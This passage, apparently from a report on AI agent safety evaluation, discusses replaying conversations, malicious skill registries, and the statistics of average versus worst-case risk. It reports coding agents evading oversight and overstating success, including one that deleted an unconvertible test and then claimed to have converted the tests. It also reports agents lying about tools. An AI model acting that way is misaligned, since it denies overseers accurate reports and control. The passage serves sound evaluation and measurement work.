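Replay is difficult for a government institute or a university because only a developer has its users' private conversations. Researchers at OpenAI tested WildChat as a public substitute. It contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The researchers took about 100,000 of these, had newer models write the final response, and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

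For three GPT-5 models, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but not accurate enough to reliably tell which of two similar models is better.

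The results were much worse for failures connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, identified six such categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors for these categories were about 37 times larger than for the others. Short chats from 2023 can't supply a realistic set of tools for an agent in 2026. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of just a greeting.

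Outsiders can study real agent work without a developer's logs, at least in programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real coding sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from the research group Transluce's own work. Severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one case, an agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. But coding sessions poorly represent the tools that office managers install, and people who share their sessions may differ from those who don't.

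Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to check public collections of agent sessions against the companies' own private data. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the public data without seeing anyone's private conversations.

### Tools that didn't exist yesterday

A replay can include only the tools that people had at the time of the conversations. If the bookkeeping company launches a payment tool next week, last month's sessions can't show how an agent will use it. Williams and colleagues list new third-party tools and connectors among the changes that could make a forecast wrong, and caution against applying their results to sudden changes in model capabilities.

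Evaluators can use the most recent conversations available. Within a single model's deployment, misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, which suggests that fresh data would help. Changes to OpenAI's instructions for the models may have caused some of that variation. The older conversations caused only modest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, so past conversations can be a fair guide to future ones when people keep using the same tools, but not when a tool lets the agent do something new.

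Attackers are a more serious problem because they don't choose tools at random and can quickly change how common malicious skills are. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that a single campaign put more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. A replay of sessions from the month before the campaign would have included none of them.

Replay's defenders can fairly answer that it was never meant to measure resistance to attacks, and both OpenAI and the researchers recommend using it alongside adversarial tests. Still, a low forecast is not evidence that an agent can withstand an attack.

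### A worked example with ten skills

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how often an agent would have a malicious skill and act on it. Liu and colleagues, in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed that 0.16% of the skills they collected were malicious. Suppose a user installs ten skills, each drawn independently from such a collection:

Share of sets with at least one malicious skill = 1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰ ≈ 1.6%

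In OpenSkillRisk, the safest pairing of model and harness acted unsafely in about 17% of runs. If the same rate applied here:

Share of sets that lead to an unsafe action = 1.6% × 17% ≈ 0.27%

Among 10,000 agents with ten skills each, about 159 would have a malicious skill and about 27, or one in 370, would act unsafely. Each step in this estimate relies on a doubtful assumption.

The 0.16% figure is a minimum from January 2026, and it counts published skills rather than installed ones. If 20% of the skills were malicious, as Cisco reported for ClawHub, 89% of random ten-skill sets would contain at least one malicious skill.

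The skills aren't independent either. Snyk's researchers found that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once, and someone who installs one skill by an author may install others. If each skill in a set of ten has a 0.16% chance of being malicious, at most 1.6% of sets (10 × 0.16%) would contain a malicious skill, however the skills are grouped. If malicious skills always came together in tens, only 0.16% of sets would contain any, but each of those sets would contain ten.

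The 17%, which comes from Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, covers both malicious and context-dependent skills, but the 0.16% counts only malicious ones. With malicious skills alone, Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 10 of 139 runs, or about 7%. Using that rate reduces the final estimate from 0.27% to 0.11%.

Context-dependent skills would need a separate estimate. OpenSkillRisk's filters flagged 1,618 of them among 175,891 skills. If about two-thirds were false alarms, roughly 500 (0.28% of the collection) would remain, and about 2.8% of ten-skill sets would include one. Opus 4.6 acted unsafely with 28% of the benchmark's context-dependent skills, so about 0.8% of sets would lead to an unsafe action, seven times the estimate for malicious skills. For this model, misunderstandings about consent might cause more unsafe actions than deliberate attacks, although the filters could have missed many skills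 of either kind.

The estimate also assumes that the agent uses the malicious skill. OpenSkillRisk's requests usually included an instruction to do so, but the office manager might install ten skills and use only two. However, the risk grows if someone uses a malicious skill repeatedly, such as every week. If each use had an independent 17% chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one unsafe action in ten uses would be 84%. Repeated runs with the same model and skill probably aren't independent, so the real figure could be much lower.

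Finally, multiplying the two rates leaves out harm from combinations of skills that are safe separately, and any change to a skill after installation.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Even with perfect data, the worked example would give only an average:

Average risk = sum over tool sets of (share of agents with that set × failure rate with that set)

An attacker cares about a different number:

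Worst-case risk = highest failure rate among the tool sets that an attacker could get someone to install

Suppose 1,000 tool sets are equally common, and an agent behaves safely with 999 of them but always leaks a file with the other one. Its average risk of a leak is 0.1%, and a random sample of 100 sets would miss the bad one 90% of the time. An attacker who found that set and persuaded someone to install it would cause a leak every time.

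A developer with millions of users needs the average rate of harm across its users' sets of tools to estimate how many of them will be harmed. A firm deciding whether to give its assistant access to payroll has more reason to worry about the worst case, especially if somebody might target it. Random sampling can estimate the average, but finding the worst case takes a deliberate search. Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, because a better attacker might find something worse.

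A test with no failures doesn't show that the average is zero. If an agent has a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three:

No failures in n independent runs → the true rate could still be up to about 3/n, with 95% confidence

300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Sheahan and Carroll's sample of 100,000 conversations had a 95% chance of including at least one example of any failure with a true rate of 0.003%. Ruling out the worked example's rate of 0.27% would take about 1,100 clean runs, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 200,000 would take 600,000.

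The runs have to be independent, which is easy to forget when testing tools. An evaluator who runs ten tool sets 100 times each has 1,000 runs, but only ten sets. If failures depend mainly on the set, ten clean sets leave room for the agent to fail with about a quarter of all sets. (The exact formula gives 26%, since 3/n is less accurate for small samples.)

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to learn about malicious skills. At the worked example's rates, only about 16 of 1,000 random ten-skill sets would include a malicious skill. An agent that failed with 17% of such sets would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16. Collecting 263 such sets, to match the size of OpenSkillRisk, would require drawing about 16,600 random sets.

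Evaluators can search for risky skills first and correct for their rarity afterward. For rare failures in replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then adjusting the rates. The correction works only if the evaluator knows how common each kind of skill is among the agents people really use.

The rule of three also applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled. A thousand runs without a failure on last month's popular tools do not bound how often the same agent would fail with a skill that somebody later writes to defeat it.
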